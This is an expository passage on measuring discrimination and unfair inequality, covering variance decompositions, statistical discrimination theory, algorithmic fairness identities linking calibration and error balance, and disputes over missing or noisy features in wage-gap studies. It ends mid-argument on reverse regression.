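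Bonacini and colleagues describe their estimates as lower bounds, since the survey lacks circumstances such as parents' wealth and the neighbourhood where someone grew up. By the law of total variance, recording more circumstances could only raise the true share. They also use household income, which hides much of the difference between men and women because it assigns the same income to both members of a couple. The variation within types need not come from effort, since it includes luck, data errors and the effects of any circumstance the survey leaves out.

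Another objection is that the measure considers only averages. Suppose that people of each type make either a low or a high effort, in equal numbers:

| | Low effort | High effort | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Type 2 | 15 | 25 | 20 |

The between-type variance is zero, yet people of different types get different incomes for the same effort. Bonacini and colleagues therefore also require every type to have the same within-type variance. The incomes in this table would not meet that condition. As they acknowledge, equal variances still don't guarantee equal rewards for equal effort, so the condition is only an approximation.

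Equalizing the types' averages can conflict with rewarding equal effort equally. If we take 2 from each low-effort person of type 2 and give it to a low-effort person of type 1, the first person's income falls from 15 to 13 and the second's rises from 10 to 12. People who make the same effort now have more similar incomes, but the types' averages are no longer equal, at 21 for type 1 and 19 for type 2. Bonacini and colleagues cite a proof by Fleurbaey and Peragine that no consistent ranking of societies can satisfy both principles, so anyone who measures inequality of opportunity has to choose between them or accept a compromise.

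The choice can change the answer greatly. Bonacini and colleagues also divided each type into quarters by income, treating a person's rank within their type as a measure of effort. They counted all inequality among people in the same quarter as unfair. This put the unfair share in 2019 at 33%, about six times the between-type share. That is probably too high, because it includes income differences between people of the same type in the same quarter. The top quarter, where incomes are most spread out, accounted for 83% of the inequality counted as unfair.

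Economists also disagree about what within-group inequality means. If everyone in A gets a 10% rise, relative incomes inside A stay the same, but the variance inside A rises by 21%. Fleurbaey, Lambert and colleagues discuss an alternative in *Within-group inequality* (2024). It first rescales incomes so that all groups have the same average, so a 10% rise for everyone in a group doesn't change the within-group part. But they show that, for the Gini index of inequality, the between-group part of this alternative depends on inequality within the groups. They propose combining the between-group part of the usual split with the within-group part of the alternative, which leaves a different remainder to interpret.

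### When groups are small

Estimates of between-group variance are too high on average, because a small group's mean depends partly on chance. Suppose ten groups each have 25 applicants and everyone has the same 42% chance of getting a job. The groups' hiring rates will still differ, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, give the exact size of the error when the measure is the ordinary variance of the groups' estimated rates, with every group counting equally:

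expected estimate = true variance + average squared standard error

The standard error measures how much a group's rate would vary from sample to sample. In the example, its square is 0.42 × 0.58 / 25 = 0.0097 for every group. We can correct the estimate by subtracting the average squared standard error and reporting zero if the result is negative.

Confidence intervals need a further correction. Analysts often calculate them by bootstrapping, which draws many new samples from the data and recalculates the estimate for each one. The new samples contain the chance variation in the original data plus more from the redrawing, so the analyst has to subtract roughly twice as much as for the original estimate. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 equally sized groups with no true differences, this double correction raised the share of 95% intervals that included the true variance of zero from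 0% to 99.7%.

They then tested a model that predicts which Americans earn more than $50,000 a year. Among people who did, the share that the model correctly identified seemed to vary between racial groups and between age groups. After the double correction, the intervals included zero. The data are too sparse to rule out that the model works equally well for every group, but they don't show that it does.

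The same error affects measures of opportunity, which often use many types. Bonacini and colleagues used up to 100 types and excluded only those with fewer than three people. In a sample of 5,000 people, chance alone would produce a between-type share of about 2% even if the 100 types didn't really differ. Calling their estimates lower bounds accounts for missing circumstances, which may make them too low, but not for chance, which may make them too high.

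### Average and spread in linear models

Between-group variance also appears in research on algorithmic decisions, applied to a model's predictions instead of people's actual outcomes. Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, consider a model fair only if its predictions have the same distribution in every group. They measure unfairness by how far each group's predictions would have to move to reach a common distribution, using the average squared distance. If the predictions follow a bell curve in each group, a shift and a change of scale are enough, so

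unfairness = Var(group averages) + Var(group standard deviations)

The first term is the between-group variance of the predictions. The second is the variance of the groups' standard deviations, which is zero whenever the groups have equal spread. It differs from the within-group term in the law of total variance, which averages the variances inside the groups and so is positive even if the groups are identical.

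Suppose a model of hourly wages adds $2 for being in A, and that A's features add another $3 on average. With groups of equal size, the unfairness in averages is 0.25 × (2 + 3)² = 6.25. Multiplying out the square gives three sources:

- a direct part from group membership, 0.25 × 2² = 1;
- an indirect part from the features, 0.25 × 3² = 2.25;
- an interaction, 0.25 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 3.

If the standard deviation of the predictions is $8 in A and $4 in B, the difference in spread adds 0.25 × (8 − 4)² = 4, for a total of 10.25.

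The interaction is the largest of the three sources in the averages, and it appears only because the measure squares the gap. It is unrelated to the interaction in Kitagawa's three-part split, which would be zero here because the model gives features the same value in both groups. If the model instead subtracted $3 for being in A, the three sources would be 2.25, 2.25 and −4.5, and the groups' averages would be equal. For most purposes, "$2 from the mapping and $3 from the features" is easier to understand than the squared version, but squaring puts differences in average and in spread on one scale.

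Tierny and colleagues also derive the most accurate predictions that meet their standard. Their method gives each group's predictions the same average and standard deviation while keeping everyone's rank within their group. They compared it with removing the group variable from the model, and measured unfairness as the largest difference between groups in the share of predictions below any cutoff. For law students' grades, removing race reduced this difference from 0.43 to 0.13, and their method reduced it to 0.07. For crime rates in American communities, which they grouped by the size of the Black population, removing the group variable only reduced it from 0.61 to 0.55. Their method reduced it to 0.12, but the share of variance that the model explained within groups fell from 0.46 to 0.38.

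The method does this by using a different formula for each group, so two people with the same features can get different predictions because of their group. An employer who used the method to remove a disparity in hiring would therefore be practising direct discrimination as defined here.

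## Can unbiased predictions still lead to unequal selection?

An employer has to use evidence such as a test or an interview to estimate how well an applicant would do the job. Suppose the estimates are unbiased, so they are neither too high nor too low on average for either group. If the two groups are equally good, their average estimates are also equal. The employer may still select far more people from one group, because the number of people above a cut-off depends on the spread of the estimates as well as their average.

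### Why noise narrows the estimates

Let Q be an applicant's quality and S the evidence about it. The best estimate is E[Q | S], the average quality of people in the same group with the same evidence. By the law of total expectation, these estimates average out to the group's average quality. The law of total variance describes their spread:

Var(Q) = Var(E[Q | S]) + E[Var(Q | S)]

The left-hand side is the variance of quality. The right-hand side adds the variance of the best estimates to the average uncertainty that remains after the employer sees the evidence. Perfect evidence leaves no uncertainty, so the estimates vary as much as quality does. If the evidence is worthless, the best estimate for everyone is the group average. Noisier evidence increases the remaining uncertainty, and since the total is fixed, the estimates must vary less.

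For an exact formula, suppose that quality follows a bell curve, or normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The evidence is a test score equal to quality plus noise. The noise is also normal, has mean zero and standard deviation ν, and is independent of quality. The variance of the score is then σ² + ν², and the share of it that comes from quality is the test's reliability:

r = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

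Consider the quantity Q − rS. Its covariance with S is σ² − r(σ² + ν²), which is zero. When two quantities are jointly normal, zero covariance means that they are independent, so knowing the score doesn't help to predict Q − rS. Its average is μ − rμ at every score, and therefore

E[Q | S] = μ + r(S − μ)

The best estimate moves only a fraction r of the way from the group average to the score. Its variance is r²(σ² + ν²), which simplifies to rσ², and the remaining uncertainty is (1 − r)σ².

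Suppose quality has the same mean and a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 in A and 10 in B.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the test | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Variance of the estimates | 80 | 50 |
| Remaining uncertainty | 20 | 50 |
| Standard deviation of the estimates | 8.9 | 7.1 |
| Share above a cut-off 15 above the mean | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| Share above a cut-off at the mean | 50% | 50% |
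| Share above a cut-off 15 below the mean | 95.3% | 98.3% |

With the high cut-off, A's applicants are almost three times as likely to get a job as B's. The difference is even larger among equally good applicants. Someone whose true quality is 20 above the mean has a 60% chance of passing in A and a 16% chance in B.

Noisy evidence helps a group instead of hurting it when places are plentiful enough that the cut-off is below the mean. The employer then rejects only applicants it has strong evidence against, and it has such evidence less often for B. It rejects 4.7% of A's applicants and 1.7% of B's.

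### Different cut-offs for the same test

An applicant from A needs a test score 18.75 above the mean (15/0.8) to reach an estimate 15 above it, whereas an applicant from B needs a score 30 above it (15/0.5). If one applicant from each group scores 25 above the mean, the employer hires the one from A and rejects the one from B. This is direct discrimination as defined here, even though the employer doesn't dislike B or hold false beliefs about it. Economists call it statistical discrimination, which means using someone's group to help predict something the employer can't observe.

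This employer's gap in hiring rates is 3.0 percentage points, and its decomposition depends on whether the file records test scores or true quality. If it records test scores, and A's mapping is the reference, the features part is −4.6 points and the mapping part is 7.6. The features part is negative because noise spreads B's scores out, so more of them are very high. If the file recorded true quality instead, the features part would be zero, because quality has the same distribution in both groups, and the mapping part would be the whole 3.0 points.

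An employer that ignores group and applies one cut-off to the raw scores also selects the two groups at different rates. With the cut-off at 15 above the mean, 9.0% of A's applicants and 14.4% of B's pass. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) analyses this case and shows that selection by raw estimates can underrepresent the group whose estimates are less noisy. The employer may not know that the noise differs, or may know but refuse to use information about group. The same difference in noise can therefore favour either group, depending on whether the employer corrects for it.

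### Phelps's theory

The economist Edmund Phelps set out the statistical theory in a three-page article, *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972). He compares an employer to a traveller in a strange town who always eats outside the hotel. The hotel's food will sometimes be better, but the rule is rational if finding out about each restaurant costs too much and the hotel is worse at least half the time. Similarly, an employer who believes that one group is less qualified on average may use race or sex as a substitute for information that is expensive to collect. Unlike Gary Becker's earlier theory, which relied on employers' tastes, Phelps's applies to employers who have no objection to working with anyone.

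Most of the article concerns groups with different averages. Suppose the test has a reliability of 0.5 for everyone, average quality is 100 in group A and 90 in group B, and an applicant from each group scores 110. The best estimate of each applicant's quality is halfway between the score and the group average, so it is 105 for the applicant from A and 100 for the one from B. Phelps noted that the lower average might result from disadvantages that prejudice had caused. He added the case in which one group's test scores are less reliable only near the end of the article.

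Phelps did not claim that most discrimination is statistical, and he wrote, "Discrimination is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical."

### Equal average pay

Aigner and Cain (1977) objected in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* that Phelps's model doesn't produce discrimination between groups. If employers pay everyone their estimated productivity, then by the law of total expectation each group's average pay equals its average productivity. With the noise levels from the table, a score 25 above the mean raises pay 20 above average in A but only 12.5 in B, and a score 25 below the mean lowers it by the same amounts. High scorers in B are therefore paid less than people in A with the same scores, low scorers in B are paid more, and the two effects cancel.

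Aigner and Cain's objection depends on their definition of group discrimination, which counts a difference only when average pay is out of proportion to average productivity. By that definition, the applicant from B who scored 25 above the mean has no grounds to complain on the group's behalf. In a survey of the field, *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, Onuchic (2022) distinguishes individual-level discrimination, which is different treatment for the same test result, from group-level discrimination, which is different average treatment for groups with the same distribution of productivity. Onuchic finds only individual-level discrimination in Phelps's model.

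Aigner and Cain then looked for conditions under which unreliable tests would lower a group's average pay. One is that employers are averse to risk. Such an employer might pay the estimate minus k times the remaining uncertainty, where k measures the aversion. In the example, the remaining uncertainty is 20 in A and 50 in B. With k = 0.1, the deductions are 2 and 5, so B's members earn 3 less on average than A's, although both groups have the same average productivity.

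They doubted that risk aversion explained much. Large firms can absorb the occasional bad hire, the least risk-averse employers would bid up the wages of the group with the larger deduction, and a large deduction would make it profitable to develop better tests. They judged the pay differences between Black and white workers with the same schooling, perhaps 10% to 30%, too large for risk aversion to explain. The model also predicts that Black workers with very low scores earn more than white workers with the same scores, and they knew of no data showing this.

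Aigner and Cain's other model involves selection. In its extreme form, a test measures white applicants' productivity perfectly and is worthless for Black applicants, so every Black applicant has the same estimate, the average. If a minimum wage and hiring costs make it unprofitable to employ anyone whose estimate isn't above average, the employer hires half of the white applicants and none of the Black ones. Aigner and Cain thought this model suited college admissions better than the labour market. They cited evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, a US college entrance exam, predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white ones.

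In the selection model, unreliable tests lower a group's average pay even without a deduction for risk, because the spread of the estimates matters. If pay is the same straight-line function of the estimate for both groups, average pay depends only on the average estimate, but if the function is curved or has a jump, it also depends on the spread. As Onuchic explains, a convex pay schedule, one that rises more and more steeply, gives higher average pay to the group with more precise evidence. A decision to hire or reject has a jump at the cut-off, and which group gains depends on where the cut-off is. Onuchic also describes a 2021 result by Chambers and Echenique that if two groups have the same distribution of skill but different signals of it, there is always some set of tasks a firm could assign that would give the groups different average pay. This doesn't mean that every firm will pay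 them differently. For example, our employer hires half of each group when the cut-off is exactly at the mean.

In another line of research, which Onuchic traces to Kenneth Arrow, the groups' skills can become unequal because employers expect them to be. In a 1993 model by Coate and Loury, workers decide whether to pay for training, and firms see only an imperfect signal of who has trained. If firms expect few people in B to train, they trust a good signal from B less. Training then benefits B's members less often, so fewer of them train, and the firms' belief proves correct. The firms' estimates are unbiased, but they help keep the groups unequal.

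Recent models still use unequal noise. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), which accompanies a large experiment with fictitious résumés, includes a model in which subjective evaluation is noisier for minority applicants, while objective evidence is equally precise for everyone. The disadvantage therefore depends on how much weight a job gives to subjective impressions. In the model in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026), if both groups' signals are precise enough, the group with the noisier signals has a lower approval rate and a lower average payoff. Yet a selector who could invite only one application would prefer to invite it from that group. A lower approval rate at one stage therefore doesn't show that the selector prefers the other group at every stage.

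### "Bayesian injustice"

The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Bernhard Salow argue in *Bayesian Injustice* (2023) that unequal noise should be treated as a moral problem. They begin with two buckets of coins. In both buckets, each coin is equally likely to have a ⅔ or a ⅓ chance of landing heads. You may toss each coin from one bucket once and each coin from the other twice, and then you must bet on a coin to land heads. A coin that landed heads on its only toss has an estimated 5/9 chance (about 56%) of landing heads again, while a coin that landed heads on both tosses has an estimated 60% chance. The best bets therefore all come from the bucket whose coins you tossed twice, although its coins are no better.

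Dorst and Salow call people more "legible" when the evidence about them is better. Their main example is a graduate programme with 10 places and 200 applicants, half of them from prestigious universities. Applicants' chances of completing the programme average 50% and have the same distribution in both halves. The committee knows the prestigious universities and their referees well. If a familiar referee puts a student's chance at 80%, the committee's estimate rises to nearly 80%, but the same statement from an unknown referee might raise it only to 60%.

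In this example, the noise in the estimates has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points for applicants from prestigious universities and 10 for the others. The committee admits the ten people with the highest estimates. The median class has eight students from prestigious universities, and they outnumber the others in 84% of classes. An applicant whose true chance of finishing is 70% has a 73% probability of admission if they come from a prestigious university and 26% if they don't.

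On one view, nobody on the committee is at fault, because each member reasons correctly from the evidence, and the injustice lies in the social structure that makes some people more legible than others. Dorst and Salow worry that this view invites complacency. On the other view, the committee violates a "zetetic" duty, a duty about how to gather and manage evidence. The committee could level down by ignoring the additional information about familiar applicants, for instance by banning interviews, or level up by spending more time on applicants it knows less about. Dorst and Salow think either can be justified within reason.

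Levelling down makes the committee worse at recognizing good applicants from prestigious universities without making it better at recognizing those from other universities. Levelling up takes time and money, but it helps the committee choose better students.

One reader objected that this makes the situation hard to believe. If applicants from ordinary universities were just as good, a department could investigate them more closely, admit the best and become more prestigious. Departments don't do this, which is some evidence that the applicants are not as good or that the additional information is unobtainable. The reader is right to treat equal quality as an assumption, since the model can't prove it. But departments might also pass up the opportunity because the gain is small. In the earlier example, with 100 applicants in each group and 10 places, reducing B's noise from 10 to 5 would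 raise the average quality of the people selected from about 16.8 to 18.4 points above the mean. A gain of 1.6 points, when quality has a standard deviation of 10, might not justify the work of investigating 100 people more closely.

A reader of *Bayesian Injustice* on the forum LessWrong wrote that, with 90 places for 100 applicants, the argument implies that applicants from prestigious universities would be at a disadvantage, which didn't match the reader's impression of real admissions. Dorst agreed about the implication. The same reader added that applicants have some control over how much a committee can learn about them. A weak student can ask for a reference from someone who knows little about the class instead of someone who knows it well, so a committee has some reason to treat vague evidence as a bad sign. Dorst had not considered this and was unsure how to model it. If weaker applicants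 do hide information, the noisier group's estimates should fall on average, which could hurt that group even when places are plentiful.

### Equal noise and unequal averages

Noise can produce unequal selection even when it is the same for everyone. Khani and Liang (2019) showed in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* that unlimited data wouldn't necessarily fix a machine-learning model's worse performance on one group, which researchers at the time usually attributed to a shortage of data about that group. Adding the same amount of noise to everyone's features makes a model's errors differ between groups if the groups' features have different distributions. On three real datasets, noise increased the difference in errors where the groups' distributions differed but not where they were similar.

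An article on the blog of the Stanford AI Lab explains the mechanism with an imaginary city that wants to hire everyone whose skill is above zero. Skill has a standard deviation of 1 and so does the noise in the city's exam. To make as few mistakes as possible, the city should hire people whose estimated skill is above zero, which means setting the cut-off for the exam score at

−μ × (variance of noise / variance of skill)

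where μ is the group's average skill. For a group with an average of 0 the cut-off is 0, and for a group with an average of −1 it is 1. Someone whose true skill is 1 therefore has an 84% chance of a job in the first group and a 50% chance in the second. If the exam had no noise, both cut-offs would be zero and both people would get the job.

Removing group from the data may not prevent unequal selection, because other features may carry the same information. *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) used a US Census Bureau survey to predict who would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills in 2016. The model used only people's assets, debts and monthly income from two years earlier. Among people who did pay, those with at most a high school degree were still less likely to be classified as creditworthy than those with more education.

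Reich proved that creditworthy people in the lower-average group can have at least as good a chance of approval as those in the other group only if either their group makes up a larger share of approved applicants than of creditworthy ones, or the lender's decisions about their group are more accurate. Reich recommends improving accuracy by collecting more data about the lower-average group, and calls this "affirmative information". It resembles Dorst and Salow's levelling up. Reich finds that it works like affirmative action where standards are selective, which fits the reversal at low cut-offs.

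### Calibration and error balance

Whether such a prediction is fair depends on whether we compare people with the same score or people with the same outcome. Each comparison has its own standard of fairness.

A score Z is calibrated if people with a score of z have an average outcome of z, so that E[Y | Z = z] = z. For example, 66% of people with a score of 0.66 should have an outcome of 1. A score is calibrated within groups if this also holds for A and B separately, so that people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups. Error balance instead requires people with the same outcome to have the same average score, whichever group they belong to.

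In the earlier example of the employer with 1,000 applicants, a model could predict who will get a job from qualification alone. It would score each applicant by the overall hiring rate at their qualification level, which is 0.66 for the highly qualified and 0.18 for the rest. The model would be calibrated overall, but it would meet neither of the standards that compare groups.

| People compared | Quantity | A | B | Difference | Weight | Product |
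|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.66 | Hiring rate | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.0120 |
| Score 0.18 | Hiring rate | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.120 | 0.0240 |
| Got a job | Average score | 0.553 | 0.564 | −0.011 | 0.096 | −0.0010 |
| Got no job | Average score | 0.368 | 0.290 | 0.078 | 0.139 | 0.0108 |

Each row's weight is its share of all applicants times the variance of group membership within it, so a row counts for more if it has many people and an even mix of A and B. The top two products add up to 0.036, the weighted miscalibration, and the bottom two add up to 0.0098, the weighted error imbalance. The total is 0.0458.

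### Deriving the identity

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, proved that for a calibrated score and a yes-or-no outcome, this total depends on only two things:

miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × [P(A | Y = 1) − P(A | Y = 0)]

The mean squared error, the average of (Y − Z)², measures how inaccurate the predictions are. The bracket is A's share of the people with outcome 1 minus its share of the people with outcome 0.

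The proof applies the law of total covariance twice. As before, G is 1 for people in A and 0 for people in B. For a two-valued variable, covariance is variance times the difference in averages, so the weighted sums in the table are average covariances:

miscalibration = E[Cov(Y, G | Z)]
imbalance = E[Cov(Z, G | Y)]

Begin by splitting the covariance of outcome and group by score. Calibration means that E[Y | Z] = Z, so

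Cov(Y, G) = miscalibration + Cov(Z, E[G | Z])

The last term equals Cov(Z, G), because averaging G among people with the same score doesn't change its covariance with the score. Now split that covariance by outcome:

Cov(Z, G) = imbalance + Cov(E[Z | Y], E[G | Y])

Combining the two lines gives

miscalibration + imbalance = Cov(Y, G) − Cov(E[Z | Y], E[G | Y])

Write Δ for the bracket in the identity. Since Y is either 0 or 1, E[G | Y] is a constant plus ΔY. The first term on the right is therefore Δ · Var(Y), and the second is Δ · Cov(Z, Y). By calibration, Cov(Z, Y) = Var(Z), which leaves

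miscalibration + imbalance = Δ · [Var(Y) − Var(Z)]

By the law of total variance, Var(Y) − Var(Z) is the average variance of the outcome among people with the same score. For a calibrated score, this average is the mean squared error.

In the example, the variance of hiring is 0.2436 and the variance of the scores is 0.0576, so the mean squared error is the difference, 0.186. A's applicants are 270 of the 420 who got jobs and 230 of the 580 who didn't, so Δ is 0.643 − 0.397 = 0.246. Multiplying the mean squared error by Δ gives 0.0458, as in the table.

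### What follows from the identity

If a score had no miscalibration and no imbalance, the right-hand side of the identity would be zero, so either the predictions would be perfect or the groups would have the same average outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that no score can avoid both problems otherwise, and Chouldechova proved a related result for yes-or-no classifications in 2017. The identity also gives the amount of unfairness that must remain when predictions are imperfect and the groups' average outcomes differ. Elzayn and Goldin call this amount the "total unfairness budget".

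Suppose the model in the example uses group as well as qualification. Its scores become the four actual hiring rates, which are 0.7 and 0.3 in A and 0.6 and 0.1 in B. It is now calibrated within groups, so miscalibration falls from 0.036 to zero. The mean squared error falls slightly, from 0.186 to 0.18, and the total falls from 0.0458 to 0.0443. But all of that total is now imbalance, which was only 0.0098 before. Greater accuracy reduces the total, which is why Elzayn and Goldin describe accuracy and fairness as complements, but here a small gain in accuracy comes with more than four times as much imbalance.

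They examined the identity on four standard datasets. The best known, COMPAS, covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, and whether they reoffended within two years. The others cover American incomes, German loans and a Portuguese bank's marketing. They trained four types of model, starting with one feature and adding more, and recalibrated each model's scores. As the models became more accurate, the total fell almost exactly as the formula requires. Since the formula is an identity, this mainly confirms that the recalibration and the estimates work well enough in samples of ordinary size. The data were needed to find out how the total divides. The shares of miscalibration and imbalance shifted as features were added, and sometimes changed sign.

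Elzayn and Goldin's other experiments are more informative because the identity doesn't determine what a given fairness method will do. They tried methods from two widely used software packages and found that methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other. The methods also tended to make predictions less accurate, which increased the total. As they penalized a model more heavily for imbalance, imbalance fell but miscalibration and the total grew. On the COMPAS data, penalizing imbalance only among people who reoffended reversed the direction of the imbalance among those who didn't.

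### What the total leaves out

The link to accuracy holds only for yes-or-no outcomes. In general, the total is the covariance between A's share at each outcome level and the average prediction error at that level, which can be zero even when predictions are poor. Elzayn and Goldin give an example in which outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model's only input is whether someone's outcome is above one half, and it predicts 0.75 if it is and 0.25 if it isn't. One group makes up 90% of the people in the upper half and 10% of those in the lower half, but group membership is unrelated to the outcome within each half. The model is calibrated within groups and perfectly balanced, although its predictions are imprecise and the groups' average outcomes differ.

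The total is also a net figure, so unfairness in opposite directions cancels, which can hide the problem that unequal noise creates. Suppose that A and B are the same size and half of each group is suitable for a job. Half of A's applicants score 0.8 and half score 0.2, while in B half score 0.6 and half score 0.4. Both groups' scores are calibrated. Suitable applicants average 0.68 in A and 0.52 in B, a difference of 0.16 in A's favour. Unsuitable applicants average 0.32 in A and 0.48 in B, a difference of 0.16 in B's favour. The two differences have equal weights, so the imbalance and the total are both zero. But an employer that hires people with scores above 0.7 would hire half of A and nobody from B.

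Elzayn and Goldin say that such offsets need not be morally acceptable. A regulator could instead look at the largest imbalance at any outcome level, or add up the absolute values of the imbalances. Either measure would reveal the problem in this example.

Finally, miscalibration and imbalance are both measured against the recorded outcome, which is taken as the truth. If that outcome is an employer's decision, a model that predicted every decision correctly would have a mean squared error of zero, and therefore no miscalibration or imbalance. In the running example, its predictions would still differ between the groups by 24 percentage points, as the employer's decisions do.

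## Does an unexplained gap show discrimination?

With A's mapping as the reference, the mapping part accounts for 16 points of the 24-point hiring gap. If only qualification matters for the job, an employer who ignored group would produce no mapping part, except by chance. The case for calling the mapping part discrimination depends on the assumption that only qualification matters.

Oaxaca defends the label "discrimination" against economists who prefer "unexplained". He argues that researchers use the same method to compare union with non-union workers, or public with private employees, and nobody calls those differences unexplained. The wage equations are standard in labor economics, and he sees no reason why they should become unreliable only when the groups are men and women. He adds that missing features can make an estimate of discrimination too low as well as too high.

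He is right about the double standard, but that doesn't establish which label is correct. An estimated union premium would also be wrong if unionized firms hired workers who were better in ways not recorded in the data.

### A missing feature

Let U be a feature that affects the outcome but isn't in the file, and write m_g(x, u) for the outcome mapping that uses both X and U. By the law of total expectation, the mapping we can measure is an average over U:

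m_g(x) = E[m_g(x, U) | X = x, G = g]

Subtract B's version from A's, then add and subtract what B's members would get under A's full mapping:

m_A(x) − m_B(x) = E[m_A(x, U) − m_B(x, U) | X = x, G = B]
+ (E[m_A(x, U) | X = x, G = A] − E[m_A(x, U) | X = x, G = B])

Now average over B's members. The first line becomes the mapping part we would find if the file included U. The second line is the error, which is really a features part for U among people with the same X. If each unit of U raises A's average outcome by γ, then

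error = γ × (average over B's members of E[U | X, G = A] − E[U | X, G = B])

Suppose the employer also looks at whether applicants have a licence, and hires at the same rates from both groups:

| Qualification | Hired with licence | Hired without | A's applicants with licence | B's applicants with licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 40% | 75% | 50% |
| Low | 50% | 0% | 60% | 20% |

Among the highly qualified, A's hiring rate is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70% and B's is 60%. Among the rest, the rates are 30% for A and 10% for B. These rates match the running example, so an analyst who doesn't know about licences finds a mapping part of 16 points even though the employer treats the groups identically.

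The error can also be negative. If a licence raised the hiring rate of A's applicants by 40 percentage points, and B's applicants were 25 points more likely to have one at each level of qualification, the error would be −10 points and the true mapping part would be 26 points instead of 16.

A missing feature causes no error if it is equally common in both groups among people with the same recorded features, no matter how much it affects the outcome. IZA World of Labor's *Identifying and measuring economic discrimination* gives a similar condition for a valid decomposition, which the recorded data can't confirm: unrecorded features must be independent of group, given the recorded ones.

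### Test scores and the US racial wage gap

One long dispute about missing features is over the wage gap between Black and white Americans. Most studies had measured skill by years of schooling. In *The Role of Premarket Factors in Black-White Wage Differences*, Neal and Johnson (1996) instead used scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which the US military uses to screen recruits. A national survey had given the test to thousands of young people in 1980. Neal and Johnson kept those who were 18 or younger at the time, few of whom had started full-time work or college, and compared their wages in 1990 and 1991, when they were 26 to 29.

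The table shows how far the average log wages of Black workers differed from those of white workers of the same sex.

| Features used, besides age | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.244 | −0.185 |
| Years of schooling | −0.196 | −0.155 |
| Test score | −0.072 | +0.035 |

Controlling for the test score reduces the racial pay gap among men from about 22% to about 7%. Controlling for schooling reduces it far less, because Black test-takers scored about one standard deviation lower on average.

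If the test underrated Black workers' skills, differences in scores would explain too much of the wage gap. Neal and Johnson rely on a National Academy of Sciences study that compared scores with hands-on performance in military jobs, such as Marine rifleman, and found that the scores slightly overpredicted Black recruits' performance. They concluded that the obstacles Black children face in acquiring skills account for most of the wage gap, though they also found some evidence of discrimination by employers. Carneiro, Heckman and Masterov (2003) report in *Labor Market Discrimination and Racial Differences in Premarket Factors* that critics replied that families who expect unfair rewards for skills may invest less in them, so the scores could themselves reflect discrimination.

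Lang and Manove (2006), in *Education and Labor-Market Discrimination*, raised a different objection. Black men get about 1.2 more years of schooling than white men with the same test score. If employers reward schooling, Black men should earn more than white men with the same score, yet they earn slightly less. When Lang and Manove controlled for both schooling and the test score, they found an earnings gap of about 15%. In the formula above, schooling was a missing feature with a negative error.

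They illustrate the point with a market that pays every Black worker what it would pay an equally able white worker with one year less of schooling. Black workers respond by staying in school a year longer. Comparing workers by ability alone then shows equal wages, although each Black worker needed an extra year of schooling to earn the same amount.

Neal and Johnson had considered adding schooling but decided against it, partly because years in school measure skill imprecisely and may overstate it for pupils of poor schools. Their estimates with both features ranged from −0.054 to −0.093, much smaller than Lang and Manove's 15%. Lang and Manove used wages from 1996 to 2000, which may explain some of the difference. They also tested the argument about poor schools by adding measures such as teachers' education, library books and dropout rates, and the gap barely changed.

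Lang and Manove suggest that Black workers get the extra schooling because employers find it harder to judge those with little education, which gives them more reason to prove themselves with qualifications. But this theory predicts higher wages for Black men at a given test score, and the data don't show that. Lang and Manove acknowledge that the rest of the gap could reflect discrimination or other missing features.

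### Noisy measures

A feature can be in the file and still cause an error if the record is inaccurate. Suppose the true feature is T, its group averages are μ_A and μ_B, and the average outcome is a_g + βT. The file contains X, which is T plus random noise, with the same reliability r within each group. The formula for the employer's noisy test then applies within each group:

E[T | X = x, G = g] = μ_g + r(x − μ_g)

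The measured outcome mapping is therefore

m_g(x) = a_g + β(1 − r)μ_g + βr · x

The measured slope is only r times the true one, and the constant now contains the group's average. Applying the usual split gives

features part = rβ(μ_A − μ_B)
mapping part = (a_A − a_B) + (1 − r)β(μ_A − μ_B)

So a share 1 − r of the feature's true contribution ends up in the mapping part.

Suppose an employer pays $1 an hour for each point of skill, regardless of group, and skill averages 15 in A and 10 in B. The whole $5 pay gap comes from skill. But if the file records skill with r = 0.8, the features part is $4 and the mapping part is $1. This is because, among people with a recorded skill of 12, the best estimate of true skill is 12.6 for those in A and 11.6 for those in B, so those in A earn $1 more on average. If B had the higher average skill, the same measurement noise would make the mapping part too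 low.

This could matter for the test scores, which account for 0.172 of the 0.244 gap among men. If the test's reliability were 0.8, skill would account for 0.172/0.8 = 0.215, and the remaining gap would shrink from 0.072 to 0.029. The calculation assumes that schooling and all other factors can be left out, which Lang and Manove dispute.

### Reversing the regression

Around 1980, several researchers proposed reverse regression to deal with noisy measures of qualifications. The usual method, direct regression, tests whether men earn more than equally qualified women. In reverse regression, researchers predict qualifications from pay and group to test whether men are less qualified than equally paid women, then convert the difference in qualifications into money.

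Comparing the pay of equally qualified people in two groups often gives a different answer from comparing the qualifications of equally paid people. *Reverse Regression and Salary Discrimination* (Goldberger, 1984) describes a study of faculty at the University of Illinois. Men earned about $2,000 more than women with the same number of publications, which suggests discrimination against women. But women had published about two fewer articles in five years than men with the same salary, which suggests discrimination against men. In the 1960 US census, white men earned more than non-white men at every level of education, and also had more education at every level of income.

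Whether either method is right depends on how pay is related to the recorded qualifications. In an example with the same skill averages of 15 and 10, the employer pays members of A an extra $1 because they are in A.

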